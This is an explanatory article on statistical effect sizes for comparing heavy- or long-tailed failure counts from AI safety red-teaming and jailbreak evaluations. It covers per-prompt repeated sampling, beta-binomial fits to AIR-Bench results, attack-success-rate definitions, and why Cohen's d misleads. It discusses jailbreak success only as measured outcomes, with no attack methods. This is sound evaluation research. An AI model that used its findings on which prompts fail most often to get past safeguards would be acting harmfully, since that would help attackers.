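# Effect sizes for comparing heavy-tailed failure counts in AI safety evaluations

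## What is compared when failures are counted per prompt or per red-teamer?

Red teaming is the practice of attacking an AI system to find out what harmful output it can produce. The attackers may be people or programs that write attacks automatically. A common attack on a large language model (a system that generates text in reply to a written request, or prompt) is the jailbreak, which rewords or adds to a prompt to get the model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. Developers first used red teaming mainly to collect examples of bad behaviour. Increasingly, they also count the failures on each side of a comparison, for instance to decide whether a new model is safer than the old one or whether a filter reduces harmful answers.

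Failure counts per prompt or per red-teamer tend to be lopsided. Most prompts produce few failures or none, while a few produce very many, and much the same holds for red-teamers. An effect size measures how large a difference is, and with lopsided counts one reasonable effect size can favour the first model while another favours the second.

### From responses to counts

An evaluation of this kind compares two conditions, which can be two models, two safeguards, or two sets of instructions for the attackers. Each condition contains units, either prompts or human red-teamers, and each unit has a failure count.

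When failures are counted per prompt, the evaluator sends each prompt to the model and records the response. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal once and a harmful answer the next time. A single response is therefore weak evidence of how often a prompt causes failures. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) points out that with one response, a prompt's observed failure rate can only be 0 or 1. Evaluators who want a more precise estimate send the same prompt many times.

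A judge then labels each response 1 if it is a failure and 0 if it is not. The judge can be a person, a list of refusal phrases, a trained classifier or another language model with written criteria. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, write the label of response j to prompt i as Y_ij. The failure count of prompt i is the sum of its labels:

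X_i = Y_i1 + Y_i2 + … + Y_iN

Here N is the exposure, the number of responses in which the prompt could have failed. The count depends on p_i, the unobserved probability that any one response to prompt i is a failure. A count of zero does not show that p_i is zero. If the responses are independent, the probability of seeing no failures in N responses is (1 − p_i)^N. For p_i = 1% and N = 100, that is about 37% (author's calculation).

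The labels are less reliable than the calculations that use them. Broadwater and Broadwater found that their automated judge agreed with one of them on 80.0% of the 200 responses he scored by hand, and missed about a quarter of the failures he marked. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, ran eight automated evaluators from the red-teaming literature on the same 1,040 responses, which two Llama models gave under one jailbreak method. Measured success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. One classifier gave a higher rate for Llama 2 and another gave a higher rate for Llama 3, while the human labels showed little difference between the two models.

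All eight evaluators agreed on 928 of the 1,040 responses, but the other 112 include 39 of the 48 that the human annotator called successful attacks. When failures are rare, nearly all the agreement is on responses that add nothing to the failure count. The human labels came from a single annotator, so they are a reference point and may be wrong. Some judges return a score instead of a yes or no, so somebody has to choose a cutoff. On one scale from 1 to 5, Wan and colleagues got a success rate of 4.6% by counting scores of 3 and above, and 1.3% by counting only the top score.

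### People as units

When failures are counted per red-teamer, the count is the number of a person's attempts that succeeded, and exposure is the number of attempts the person made. For example, in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026), twenty students and graduates of regional universities in South Korea each spent up to 45 minutes trying to get chatbots to produce stereotypes about such graduates. They made 82 attempts and judged 52 of them successful, 16 unsuccessful and 14 too ambiguous to call. That is an average of 2.6 successes per person, or 3.3 if the ambiguous cases count as successes (author's calculation).

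*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports a public competition in which almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts and achieved over 62,000 policy violations. The average is roughly 31 successes per participant (author's calculation), which could mean that most participants had around 31, or that most had none and a few had thousands.

Exposure, the number of chances to produce a failure, needs more care with people than with prompts. An evaluator can sample exactly 100 responses to every prompt, but red-teamers stop when they like. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) reports that about 50 of its 324 crowdworkers made about 80% of the attacks. A person who elicited 40 failures may be unusually skilled or may have made a great many attempts. The usual remedy is to divide each person's failures by their attempts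 to get a failure rate, though a rate from five attempts is a much rougher estimate than one from 500.

### The same prompts or different people

A study can also compare the instructions given to the attacker, as Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) did in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. They took five instruction texts from real red-teaming exercises and rewrote each for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which made 45 sets of instructions. A language model generated all the attacks, 100 per set against each of five target models, for a total of 22,500. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions contained examples and less often when they spelled out a definition of harm. The experiment had no human participants, so it is only weak evidence about how people would respond to the same wording.

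How an analyst can compare the counts depends on how the units are assigned to conditions. If two models answer the same prompts, the design is paired. Every prompt then has a count under each model, and the analyst can subtract one from the other. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this wherever possible. Some questions are harder than others for almost any model, and subtraction removes that shared variation, which would otherwise look like noise. The paired comparison is therefore more precise when the same questions are hard for both models.

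The same people can also serve in every condition, so that each participant is compared with themselves. In the user study of *PersonaTeaming* (2026), red-teamers first altered prompts unaided, then with a tool built around preset risk categories and attack styles, and then with one built around personas. The drawback is that people learn as they go. Kim and colleagues saw participants stall at first and then improve markedly after their first success. If everyone meets the conditions in the same order, some of the later tool's apparent advantage may come from practice.

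The alternative is to use a separate group of people for each condition. No individual then has two counts to subtract, so the comparison depends on the groups being alike to begin with. Random assignment is the standard way to arrange this. Ganguli and colleagues assigned red-team members to models at random and did not tell them which model they were attacking. Random assignment balances groups on average and over many people. It is less reliable when a handful of people account for most of the attacks, because the group with the most prolific attacker will look different for that reason alone.

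### Two invented models

Suppose two models, P and Q, each give 100 responses to each of ten prompts, so the exposure is the same throughout. The table lists each model's failure counts from lowest to highest, so the first count for P and the first count for Q may come from different prompts.

| Model | Failure counts for ten prompts | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 88 | 10 | 1 |
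| Q | 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6 | 4 | 4 |

The mean is the sum of the counts divided by the number of units. The median is the middle count when the counts are sorted, or the average of the middle two if the number of units is even. The standard deviation measures how far the counts spread around their mean. Calculating it involves squaring each count's distance from the mean, adding up the squares, dividing by the number of units minus one, and taking the square root.

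Q's mean and median are equal, and every prompt's count is within two failures of them. P's mean is ten times its median, and none of its prompts has a count near 10. One prompt accounts for 88% of P's failures. Counts like P's are long-tailed, meaning that most units have few or no failures and a few have very many. Statisticians reserve "heavy-tailed" for quantities that have no upper limit and whose extreme values become rarer only slowly as they get larger. P's counts cannot exceed 100, so "long-tailed" is the safer term, but the practical problem is much the same.

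### How large, and how sure

An effect size is easy to confuse with a p-value. The p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two conditions did not really differ. It depends on both the size of the difference and the amount of data, so with enough data even a trivial difference yields a tiny p-value. Suppose one model fails in 4.0% of responses and another in 4.1%. If all responses were independent, about 300,000 per model would bring the p-value down to the usual threshold of 0.05 (author's calculation), but the difference would still be only one failure per thousand responses. With only ten prompts, on the other hand, an important difference can have a large p-value.

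This is why guides to comparing randomised systems ask for both. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026), which follows older advice from software engineering, says researchers most often leave out the effect size. It names one, Vargha-Delaney A, which is the probability that a random unit from one condition has more failures than a random unit from the other, with ties counted as half.

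Choosing an effect size also means choosing what to estimate. *evalci* (2026), a paper about software for comparing evaluations, describes an evaluation result as a noisy estimate of some quantity in a wider population. Statisticians call that quantity the estimand. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one jailbreak method that succeeds in 65% of cases and a rival that succeeds in 40%. The difference between these rates describes what happened in the test. The claim that the first method is better also covers prompts and responses outside the test, and it holds only if the two rates estimate quantities that are worth comparing. More data will make the estimates more precise but won't change what they estimate.

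### Which model is safer?

Q is safer when measured by total harmful responses. P produced 100 failures in 1,000 responses and Q produced 40. A company would want this comparison if it expected users to send these ten prompts equally often and every failure to do about the same damage. The estimand is the mean of the failure probability p over the population of prompts.

If the question is about a typical prompt, P is safer, since its median count is 1 and Q's is 4. The estimand is then the median of p, which the size of the tail doesn't affect. P's median would still be 1 if its worst prompt had failed 8 times, or all 100 times, instead of 88.

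A third question is whether any failure can be found. This matters when an attacker needs only one success and can keep sampling responses until one fails. Over 100 responses per prompt, six of P's ten prompts failed at least once, and all ten of Q's did. P is again safer, although a persistent attacker would find a failure in either model. The estimand is the at-least-one-in-k rate, the share of prompts that fail at least once in k responses. If responses are independent, it is the mean of 1 − (1 − p)^k across prompts, where p is a prompt's failure probability.

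That last answer depends heavily on k. With one response per prompt, the at-least-one-in-k rate is the ordinary failure rate, which on the observed counts would average 10% for P and 4% for Q (author's calculation). Q is therefore the safer model at k = 1, while P is safer at k = 100.

In real evaluations too, the overall failure rate can stay nearly the same while the number of prompts with at least one failure changes a lot. Broadwater and Broadwater tested Qwen 2.5 7B, a small language model, on 5,694 safety prompts in two separate runs, one with 5 responses per prompt and one with 150. The overall share of unsafe responses was 7.50% in the first run and 7.54% in the second, but the number of prompts with at least one failure roughly doubled, from 771 to 1,554. Five responses per prompt were enough to estimate the overall rate but too few to identify many of the prompts that could fail.

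The term "attack success rate" can refer to either quantity. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that it is usually the share of attack goals met, not the share of attacks that worked, so it depends on the rule for combining several attempts at one goal. They sampled 49 responses to each of 100 harmful prompts from two Llama 2 models, under each of 49 settings for how the model picks its words. The share of individual responses that counted as successes stayed around 20% under all but the most random settings, while the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 tries rose as the settings became more random. Many prompts became less likely to succeed on any given try, but others went from almost no chance to a small one, which is often enough to produce at least one success in 49 tries.

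## How unevenly are failures spread across prompts and red-teamers?

In real safety evaluations, as with the invented model P, a small share of the prompts produces most of the failures. The most detailed figures come from two runs by Broadwater and Broadwater. They used all 5,694 prompts in AIR-Bench, a benchmark (a standard set of test prompts) whose risk categories come from government regulations and company policies. They tested Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B, a small model from Google.

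| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses, 5 per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Unsafe responses, 150 per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with at least one failure in 5 | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts with at least one failure in 150 | 1,554 | 290 |

After 150 responses per prompt, 73% of the prompts had produced no failures from Qwen, and 95% had produced none from Gemma. The remaining prompts tended to produce failures repeatedly, averaging about 41 unsafe responses out of 150 for Qwen and about 19 for Gemma (author's calculations).

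Chance can't account for this. If every response to every prompt had a 7.54% probability of failure, only about 1 prompt in 130,000 would have no failures in 150 responses (author's calculation). There would probably be no such prompts among the 5,694 tested, but there were 4,140. The prompts must therefore differ greatly in how likely they are to produce failures.

Broadwater and Broadwater also tested Qwen on 313 prompts from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests, with and without standing instructions to be careful and to refuse harmful requests. Qwen gave 25 responses to each prompt in each condition, or 7,825 per condition. With the instructions, it produced 46 failures, all from 6 prompts. Without them, it produced 485, from 57 prompts. The average per failing prompt was similar, 7.7 with the instructions and 8.5 without (author's calculation), so nearly all of the improvement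 came from prompts that stopped failing. The averages differed more under the benchmark's own scoring rule, which counted 102 failures from 16 prompts with the instructions and 466 from 50 without, or 6.4 and 9.3 per failing prompt.

### Randomness and subject matter

*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) found a similar concentration with four models and only three responses per prompt. About 14.4% of responses failed, but 81.7% of the prompt-model pairs had no failures. The worst model failed in about 31.9% of its responses, and roughly two-thirds of its prompts had no failures, close to the 68% expected if each prompt either always failed or never failed.

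Temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word, probably contributes to this. Broadwater set it to 0, where repeated responses vary least. Broadwater and Broadwater used 0.2, which is also low. Given what Chouldechova and colleagues saw under more random settings, a higher temperature might spread the same number of failures over more prompts.

The 81.7% is not directly comparable with the AIR-Bench figures above, because Broadwater counted incoherent text as a failure and those figures exclude it. The number of prompts is also unclear. The paper reporting the 81.7% gives about 225, while *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, a longer account of what appears to be the same experiment, gives about 90.

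The shorter paper also reports that the estimated failure probability rises with the number of responses. On average, the share of failing responses should not depend on how many the evaluator samples, and it barely changed in the AIR-Bench data.

Failures cluster by subject as well. Broadwater and Broadwater took the 4,923 prompts that had produced no failures from Qwen in five responses and ranked them by risk with a program trained on the results of other prompts. Of the tenth ranked riskiest, 40.8% failed at least once in the 150-response run, compared with 16.0% of the whole group. For Gemma the figures were 7.1% and 3.8%. For Qwen, ranking prompts by how similar in meaning they were to prompts that had already failed worked nearly as well. The results of similar prompts therefore help predict a prompt's risk, and the 5,694 prompts, which cover only 314 distinct intents, carry less information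 than the same number of unrelated prompts would.

### The beta-binomial model

A standard statistical model, the beta-binomial, shows how differences between prompts turn into long-tailed counts. It starts by giving each prompt its own failure probability p, drawn at random from a Beta distribution. This is a family of curves between 0 and 1 with two adjustable parameters, α and β, and the height of the curve at p is proportional to

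p^(α − 1) × (1 − p)^(β − 1)

When α is below 1, the curve rises without limit towards p = 0, which means many prompts have almost no chance of failing. When β is below 1, it also rises towards p = 1, so some prompts fail nearly every time. The mean of the distribution is μ = α/(α + β).

Each prompt then gets N responses, and each response fails with that prompt's probability p, independently of the others. For a single prompt, the failure count behaves like the number of heads in N tosses of a biased coin, which statisticians call a binomial count. Across all prompts, the counts mix many coins with different biases. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, apply this model to jailbreak attempts. The probability of exactly k failures in N responses is

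Pr(k) = C(N, k) × B(k + α, N − k + β) / B(α, β)

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose which k responses fail, and B is the beta function, a standard integral. For a prompt with no failures the formula reduces to a product:

Pr(0) = β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + N − 1)/(α + β + N − 1)

Each factor is the probability that the next response is safe, given that all the earlier ones were. The factors rise toward 1 because every safe response is evidence that the prompt is low-risk.

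The model also says how much the counts should vary. Variance is the square of the standard deviation. If every prompt had the same failure probability μ, the variance of the counts would be Nμ(1 − μ). Under the beta-binomial model it is

Variance = Nμ(1 − μ)(1 + (N − 1)ρ), where ρ = 1/(α + β + 1)

The formula above adds two kinds of variation. Chance within each prompt contributes N times the average of p(1 − p), which for a Beta distribution is Nμ(1 − μ)(1 − ρ). Differences between prompts contribute N² times the variance of p, which is N²ρμ(1 − μ).

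The quantity ρ is the correlation between two responses to the same prompt. It approaches 0 when all prompts are about equally risky and 1 when each prompt either always fails or never does. The last bracket, 1 + (N − 1)ρ, measures overdispersion, the extra variation due to prompts having different failure probabilities. It grows with N because differences between prompts add up over many responses, while random variation among responses to the same prompt partly cancels out.

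The ten counts for the invented model P have a variance of 754, about 84 times the 9 that equal failure probabilities would give, so they are not compatible with ten equally risky prompts. The counts for the invented model Q have a variance of 2.2, slightly below the 3.8 that equal probabilities would give, so they are compatible with equally risky prompts (author's calculations).

### Fitting the model to AIR-Bench

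The overall failure rate and the share of prompts with no failures, both from the 150-response run, determine the Beta distribution's two parameters. This gives roughly α = 0.05 and β = 0.61 for Qwen, and roughly α = 0.011 and β = 1.7 for Gemma.

The next table compares the observed number of prompts that failed with the number expected under equal failure probabilities and under the fitted Beta distribution. The author calculated the expected numbers.

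| Model | Prompts that failed at least once | Observed | Equal probabilities | Fitted Beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | in 150 responses | 1,554 | all 5,694 | about 1,570 |
| Qwen | in 5 responses | 771 | about 1,850 | about 810 |
| Qwen | in the 5 but not in the 150 | 7 | 0 | about 7 |
| Gemma | in 150 responses | 290 | about 3,500 | about 290 |
| Gemma | in 5 responses | 84 | about 180 | about 100 |
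| Gemma | in the 5 but not in the 150 | 8 | about 70 | about 2 |

The 150-response rows agree because those data went into the fit. The other rows do test the fit, since Broadwater and Broadwater generated the two sets of responses separately. For Qwen, the fitted distribution predicts that about 86% of prompts will have no failures in five responses, close to the observed 86.5%.

Gemma's fit is worse in that it predicts about two prompts would fail in the short run and then produce no failures in 150 further responses, but eight did. One possible reason is that more prompts have failure probabilities far below 1 in 150 than the fitted curve allows for. Another is that the automated judge occasionally marked a safe response as a failure, since rare mistakes scattered over thousands of prompts would produce much the same pattern.

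For Qwen, ρ is about 0.60 and the variance of the failure counts is about 91 times what it would be if every prompt had the same failure probability. The mean is about 11 failures per prompt and the standard deviation is about 31, compared with about 3 under equal probabilities. For Gemma, ρ is about 0.37 and the variance is about 56 times the equal-probability value (author's calculations).

The fitted curves also give a rough estimate of how concentrated the failures are. About 6.5% of prompts would fail more than half the time with Qwen, and they would account for about 67% of its failures. With Gemma, only about 17 of the 5,694 prompts would fail more than half the time, but they would account for about 31% of its failures. These shares are the author's calculations from the fitted curves, not counts of individual prompts.

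Five responses per prompt were enough to estimate Qwen's overall rate because the prompts with no failures in five responses add little to it. Under the fit, they make up 86% of all prompts but contribute only about 10% of all failures (author's calculation).

All of this assumes that repeated responses to one prompt are independent. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference* warns that this may not hold for a deployed system, where temporary server conditions could affect many responses at once. Failures would then come in bursts, and some of the apparent variation between prompts could reflect when the responses were generated.

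### The tail of high counts and the tail near zero

A quantity X has a heavy right tail if, as x grows, the probability that X exceeds x shrinks more slowly than e^(−tx) for every positive t. The usual example is a power law, where that probability is proportional to x^(−a) for large x. If a is 2 or less, the variance is infinite. If a is 1 or less, the mean is also infinite, and the sample average doesn't converge to a finite value as the sample grows.

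A failure count out of 150 can't exceed 150, so its mean always exists and its standard deviation can't be more than 75. Testing more prompts will eventually give a precise estimate of the mean, but the overdispersion makes this slow. At Qwen's level, an evaluator needs about 91 times as many prompts to reach a given precision as they would if all prompts were equally risky (author's calculation).

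Research on jailbreaks also uses "heavy-tailed" for something at the opposite end of the distribution. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, set out to explain a puzzle about repeated attacks. If each attempt on a prompt succeeds with probability p, the probability that k independent attempts all come to nothing is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially. Averaged over many prompts, however, attack success had approached 100% much more slowly than that. It followed a power law:

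−log(average success rate after k attempts) ≈ a × k^(−b)

Their explanation is that some prompts have a success probability p extremely close to zero. With repeated attempts, each prompt's chance of having had no success falls exponentially, but the rates differ so much that some prompts always remain without a success. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the power law with exponent b appears if the density of p near zero is proportional to p^(b − 1) and, under mild conditions, only if it is. They call this concentration of tiny probabilities a heavy left tail.

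In data from 159 harmful prompts, several leading commercial models had such a pile, but Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, didn't. Attacks on it succeeded for every prompt within the number of attempts allowed, and their average success rate rose faster than a power law would predict.

The right tail of the counts consists of the few prompts that fail very often. They dominate the total, and a handful of responses is usually enough to find them. The left tail of the probabilities consists of prompts that almost never fail, which add very little to the total and are found only after a great many responses. A model can have one tail without the other. For example, if half the prompts fail 10% of the time and the rest have failure probabilities scattered very close to zero, no prompt has an exceptionally high count, but the number of prompts with at least one failure keeps rising slowly as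 sampling continues.

Qwen's fitted distribution has both tails. Near zero, a Beta distribution has the form that Schaeffer and colleagues describe, with b equal to α. Qwen's α of 0.05 implies that the number of prompts with failures grows very slowly as responses are added. Going from 150 to 300 responses per prompt would reveal failures in only about 140 more prompts (author's calculation). This estimate assumes the fitted curve is right in a region where nobody has tested it.

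### Is the Beta distribution the right shape?

Feng and colleagues tested the Beta assumption on 159 harmful requests, using twelve combinations of attack method, target model and judge. Nine combinations passed, one was marginal and two failed. They attributed the exceptions to borderline p-values or to unusually many requests with success rates near 0 or 1. A pass means only that the data did not clearly contradict the Beta distribution, and with 159 requests the test could easily miss a modest departure.

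Their predictions are better evidence for it. From 100 attempts per request, they estimated the share of requests on which an attack would succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts. The average error was 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12.0 for a simpler method that treated each request's observed success rate as its true rate. The simpler method assigns zero probability of later success to any request with no successes in the first 100 attempts.

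The fitted distributions also show that attack results aren't always long-tailed like the AIR-Bench counts. Feng and colleagues' estimates of α ranged from 0.15 to 1.44. At the top of that range, the attack succeeded in about 68% of attempts on average (author's calculation from the fitted parameters). Most requests then have high counts, and the outliers are requests on which the attack rarely works.

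Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues for a log-normal distribution instead of a Beta, so that the logarithm of a prompt's average success probability follows a bell curve. The two distributions differ mainly at success probabilities near zero, where a log-normal density falls off faster than any power of p, so the exponent b drifts upward as the number of attempts grows. Biroli's model, fitted to results from at most 100 attempts, extrapolated well to 10,000. However, the experiments covered five open models and set the strength of the attack so that typically 1% to 5% of attempts succeeded, which makes them a different kind of test from the unaltered AIR-Bench prompts.

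Biroli's estimates also suggest that models differ greatly in how unevenly their failures are spread across prompts. The standard deviation of the log probability was about 1.9 for Llama 3.1 8B and about 0.3 for a version of Qwen 2.5 7B without safety training. A prompt one standard deviation above the mean therefore leads to failure about 44 times as often as a prompt one standard deviation below it for Llama, but only about twice as often for that version of Qwen (author's calculations). Two models' failure counts may therefore have differently shaped distributions, even if the attack and the prompts are the same.

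The AIR-Bench totals aren't enough to choose between the two shapes, since a log-normal distribution also has two parameters to adjust. The choice matters most for predictions about far more responses than anyone has collected. It matters less when evaluators compare counts they already have, because they can calculate the common effect sizes directly from those counts.

### Evidence about human red-teamers

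There is much less evidence about red-teamers than about prompts. In the study by Ganguli and colleagues, the 50 or so most active crowdworkers each made, on average, about 22 times as many attacks as each of the others (author's calculation). That group made about 80% of the attacks, so it would have had about 80% of the successes even if everyone had been equally skilled. A long tail of successes per person is therefore not evidence that a few people are exceptionally skilled.

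Kim and colleagues studied a more tightly controlled setting, in which twenty participants averaged 4.1 attempts each. One participant made eight attempts and another made at least seven, so these two made at least 18% of all attempts (author's calculation). The attempts were therefore only mildly uneven across participants. The 45-minute session limited how far anyone could get ahead, and fourteen participants said it was too short.

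Skill also seemed to differ among participants in the same study. Those who were more sensitive to bias tended to have more successes, with a correlation of 0.49. The analysis was exploratory and covered only twenty people, so the true correlation could be much weaker or stronger.

Failure counts can have a longer tail in an open competition, where participants aren't held to a short session or a fixed number of attempts. If the organisers set no limit on attempts, a person's count has no fixed maximum, so it could at least come close to meeting the strict definition of a heavy tail. A success rate can't meet that definition because it never exceeds 1.

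The beta-binomial model can handle people who make different numbers of attempts. Feng and colleagues point out that the analyst only has to replace the common N with each unit's own number. However, the model's assumptions are harder to defend for people than for prompts. It assumes that a person's success probability is constant, but Kim and colleagues saw participants improve after their first success. Success may also encourage people to keep going or persuade them that they can stop. In either case, the number of attempts depends on the results, so the raw counts mix skill with persistence.

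None of these figures shows how successes were spread across individual red-teamers. The fitted values for Qwen and Gemma describe prompts, and there is no reason to expect the same values for people. Separating skill from persistence requires at least the number of attempts and successes for every participant, including those with no successes.

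## Why can Cohen's d mislead when a few units hold most of the failures?

Cohen's d is the difference between two means divided by a standard deviation. Li (2015), in *Effect size measures in a two-independent-samples case with nonnormal and nonhomogeneous data*, calls it the most popular effect size in psychology for comparing two separate groups. Li adds that its accuracy depends on the assumptions that the data in each group are normally distributed (in a symmetric bell curve) and that both groups have the same variance. Failure counts per prompt usually meet neither assumption.

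The formula is

d = (mean of condition 1 − mean of condition 2) / s

where s is the pooled standard deviation, calculated from

s² = ((n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₂ − 1)s₂²) / (n₁ + n₂ − 2)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of units in the two conditions, and s₁ and s₂ are the conditions' standard deviations. If the conditions have equal numbers of units, s² is the average of the two variances. Dividing by s removes the unit of measurement, so researchers can put a difference in exam marks and a difference in reaction times on one scale.

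The invented models P and Q have mean failure counts of 10 and 4, and variances of about 754 and 2.2. The average variance is 378, which makes s about 19.4, so d is 6/19.4, or 0.31. The positive sign means that P fails more. (This and all other values of d for P, Q and the AIR-Bench distributions are the author's calculations.)

Now suppose P's worst prompt had failed 8 times instead of 88. P's mean falls to 2, its variance falls to 7.1, and d becomes −0.93. The change of sign is correct, since P now has 20 failures in total and Q still has 40, but the change in size is harder to defend. The difference in total failures is one third as large as before (20 instead of 60), yet d is three times as large in magnitude (0.93 instead of 0.31).

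### The effect of one extreme count

Only the failure count for P's worst prompt changes in the next table. The counts in the last two rows are impossible with 100 responses per prompt, but they show how d changes as the count keeps growing.

| Failures from P's worst prompt | P's mean | Pooled standard deviation | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 2.2 | −0.93 |
| 28 | 4 | 6.2 | 0 |
| 48 | 6 | 10.6 | 0.19 |
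| 88 | 10 | 19.4 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 11.2 | 22.1 | 0.33 |
| 1,000 | 101.2 | 223 | 0.44 |
| 10,000 | 1,001.2 | 2,236 | 0.45 |

Between the last two rows, P's mean grows almost tenfold but d barely changes, because the extreme count raises the standard deviation as fast as it raises the mean.

Suppose each condition has n units, and one unit in condition 1 has a count x that grows while all the other counts stay fixed. Once x is large enough, the other counts hardly matter, and the calculation goes as follows:

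1. The mean of condition 1 is about x/n, and so is the difference between the means.
2. The squared distances from that mean add up to about x²(n − 1)/n. Dividing by n − 1 gives a variance of about x²/n.
3. Averaging this with the other condition's variance, which is now negligible, gives s² ≈ x²/(2n), so s ≈ x/√(2n).
4. Dividing x/n by x/√(2n) cancels x and leaves √(2/n).

The limit depends only on the number of units per condition. It is 0.45 for 10 units and 0.10 for 200. With 200 prompts per model, a single prompt with an enormous failure count pushes d towards 0.10, whatever the counts for the other 199 prompts.

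Fellows (2018) warns in *Analysis of Large Scale Web Experiments Using Sequences of Estimators* that when data from website tests have heavy tails, a few exceptional users can dominate a comparison of means, and the result may not reflect the experiment's effect on most users. Cohen's d has the same problem because the extreme units determine the difference between the means. Those units also inflate the standard deviation, which makes the difference look small. An evaluator who sees a d of 0.31 for P and Q doesn't learn from it that P's typical prompt is safer or that P produces two and a half times as many failures.

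### A twelvefold difference in the failure rate

The AIR-Bench results show the same thing on a realistic scale. Under the fitted Beta distributions, with 150 responses per prompt, Qwen's mean count is about 11.3 with a standard deviation of about 31, and Gemma's is about 0.9 with a standard deviation of about 7. The pooled standard deviation is about 22, so d is only about 0.46 even though Qwen's failure rate was about twelve times Gemma's.

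If every prompt had been equally risky for a given model, with the same two overall rates, d would have been about 4.3 instead of 0.46. The difference comes entirely from how unevenly the failures are spread across prompts. A safety team that reduced failures by the same factor on two benchmarks could therefore get very different values of d, and the smaller d might come from the benchmark where the team prevented more harm.

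Cohen's d also depends on the number of responses per prompt. The fitted distributions give a d of 0.35 with one response and 0.43 with five, even though the failure rates are the same. Extra responses average out some of the random variation within each prompt, so the standard deviation shrinks relative to the mean.

Unequal numbers of prompts would matter more. Ruscio and Gera (2013), in *Generalizations and Extensions of the Probability of Superiority Effect Size Estimator*, list unequal group sizes among the things that distort d, along with outliers, non-normal data and unequal variances. In their example of the height difference between American men and women, group sizes alone could move d only from 1.93 to 2.08. The fitted AIR-Bench variances differ by a factor of about 18, so group sizes have a far stronger effect here. If Qwen had received nine tenths of all the prompts, its large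 variance would dominate the pooled variance and d would be about 0.35, compared with about 0.87 if Gemma had received nine tenths.

Some analysts avoid pooling. Algina, Keselman and Penfield (2006), in *Confidence Intervals For An Effect Size When Variances Are Not Equal*, describe dividing the difference between the means by a single standard deviation as the classic approach. For P and Q, the effect size still depends on which standard deviation is used. It is 0.22 with P's and 4.0 with Q's.

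### Small, medium and large

Researchers usually interpret d with labels proposed by the psychologist Jacob Cohen. *The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026), a protocol for auditing which brands chatbots recommend, gives the standard values of 0.2 for small, 0.5 for medium and 0.8 for large. The labels are conventions, but for normal distributions with equal variances, d determines what percentage of units in the lower condition fall below the mean of the higher one. If d is 0.5, that percentage is 69%.

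That correspondence fails for long-tailed counts. If the counts were normally distributed, a d of 0.31 would mean that P's mean lies above about 62% of Q's counts. It actually lies above all of them, and above nine of P's own ten counts. For AIR-Bench, a d of 0.46 would likewise mean that Qwen's mean lies above about 68% of Gemma's counts. The true share is at least 95%, because 95% of Gemma's prompts had no failures.

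A simple case shows what the labels mean for failures concentrated in a few prompts. Suppose one model never fails. The other produces the same number of failures on each of a small share f of its prompts and none on the rest. With many prompts, d is

√(2f / (1 − f))

The table below gives the share f needed to reach each label, alongside the usual interpretation for normal distributions. The author calculated both columns.

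| Label | d | Normal data: units in the lower condition that lie below the higher condition's mean | Concentrated failures: prompts that must fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.2 | 58% | 2% |
| Medium | 0.5 | 69% | 11% |
| Large | 0.8 | 79% | 24% |

If one model gives a harmful answer every time to 1% of prompts and another never does, d is 0.14, which is below Cohen's threshold of 0.2 for a small effect. Few people would consider the difference that minor if those prompts asked for instructions for making weapons.

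The number of failures per bad prompt doesn't appear in the formula. Suppose two models have the same share of bad prompts, but those prompts fail 10 times in 100 for one model and 100 times in 100 for the other. Both models get the same d against a perfect model, even though total harm is ten times greater for the second.

### When the variance is infinite

When counts are bounded, d at least estimates a definite population value. This may not hold for red-teamers with no limit on their attempts, because their counts could follow a power law. If the power law's exponent a is between 1 and 2, the mean is finite but the variance is infinite. The population value of d is then undefined, or zero if one takes the formula literally, even when the two means differ.

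Software will still compute d, because every actual sample has a finite standard deviation. But the standard deviation tends to keep growing as the sample grows, so d drifts towards zero. When a is 1.5, each 64-fold increase in the number of red-teamers typically doubles the standard deviation and halves d (author's calculation). Two studies of the same difference could then report different effect sizes just because one recruited more people.

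Fernandes, Vu and colleagues (2019), in *A reproducible effect size is more useful than an irreproducible hypothesis test*, studied the problem for gene-sequencing data. They simulated comparisons with 2 to 40 samples per group, drawn from several distributions. One was the Cauchy distribution, which is symmetric and has tails so heavy that it has no mean or variance. They note that d should be undefined for it. When both groups came from the same distribution, the median d was correctly zero, but the size of the most extreme 1% of d values depended on the distribution. In small samples, these values were much larger for Cauchy data than for the other distributions, and in large samples they tended to be smaller. How surprising a given d is therefore depends on the distribution, which the analyst usually doesn't know. Fernandes and colleagues still prefer d when the data are normal.

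### Taking logarithms first

To reduce the influence of extreme counts, analysts often take the logarithm of each count before comparing means. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so they usually add 1 to every count first. The mean of log(1 + count) is 1.02 for P and 1.57 for Q, so Q now looks worse, with a d of −0.55.

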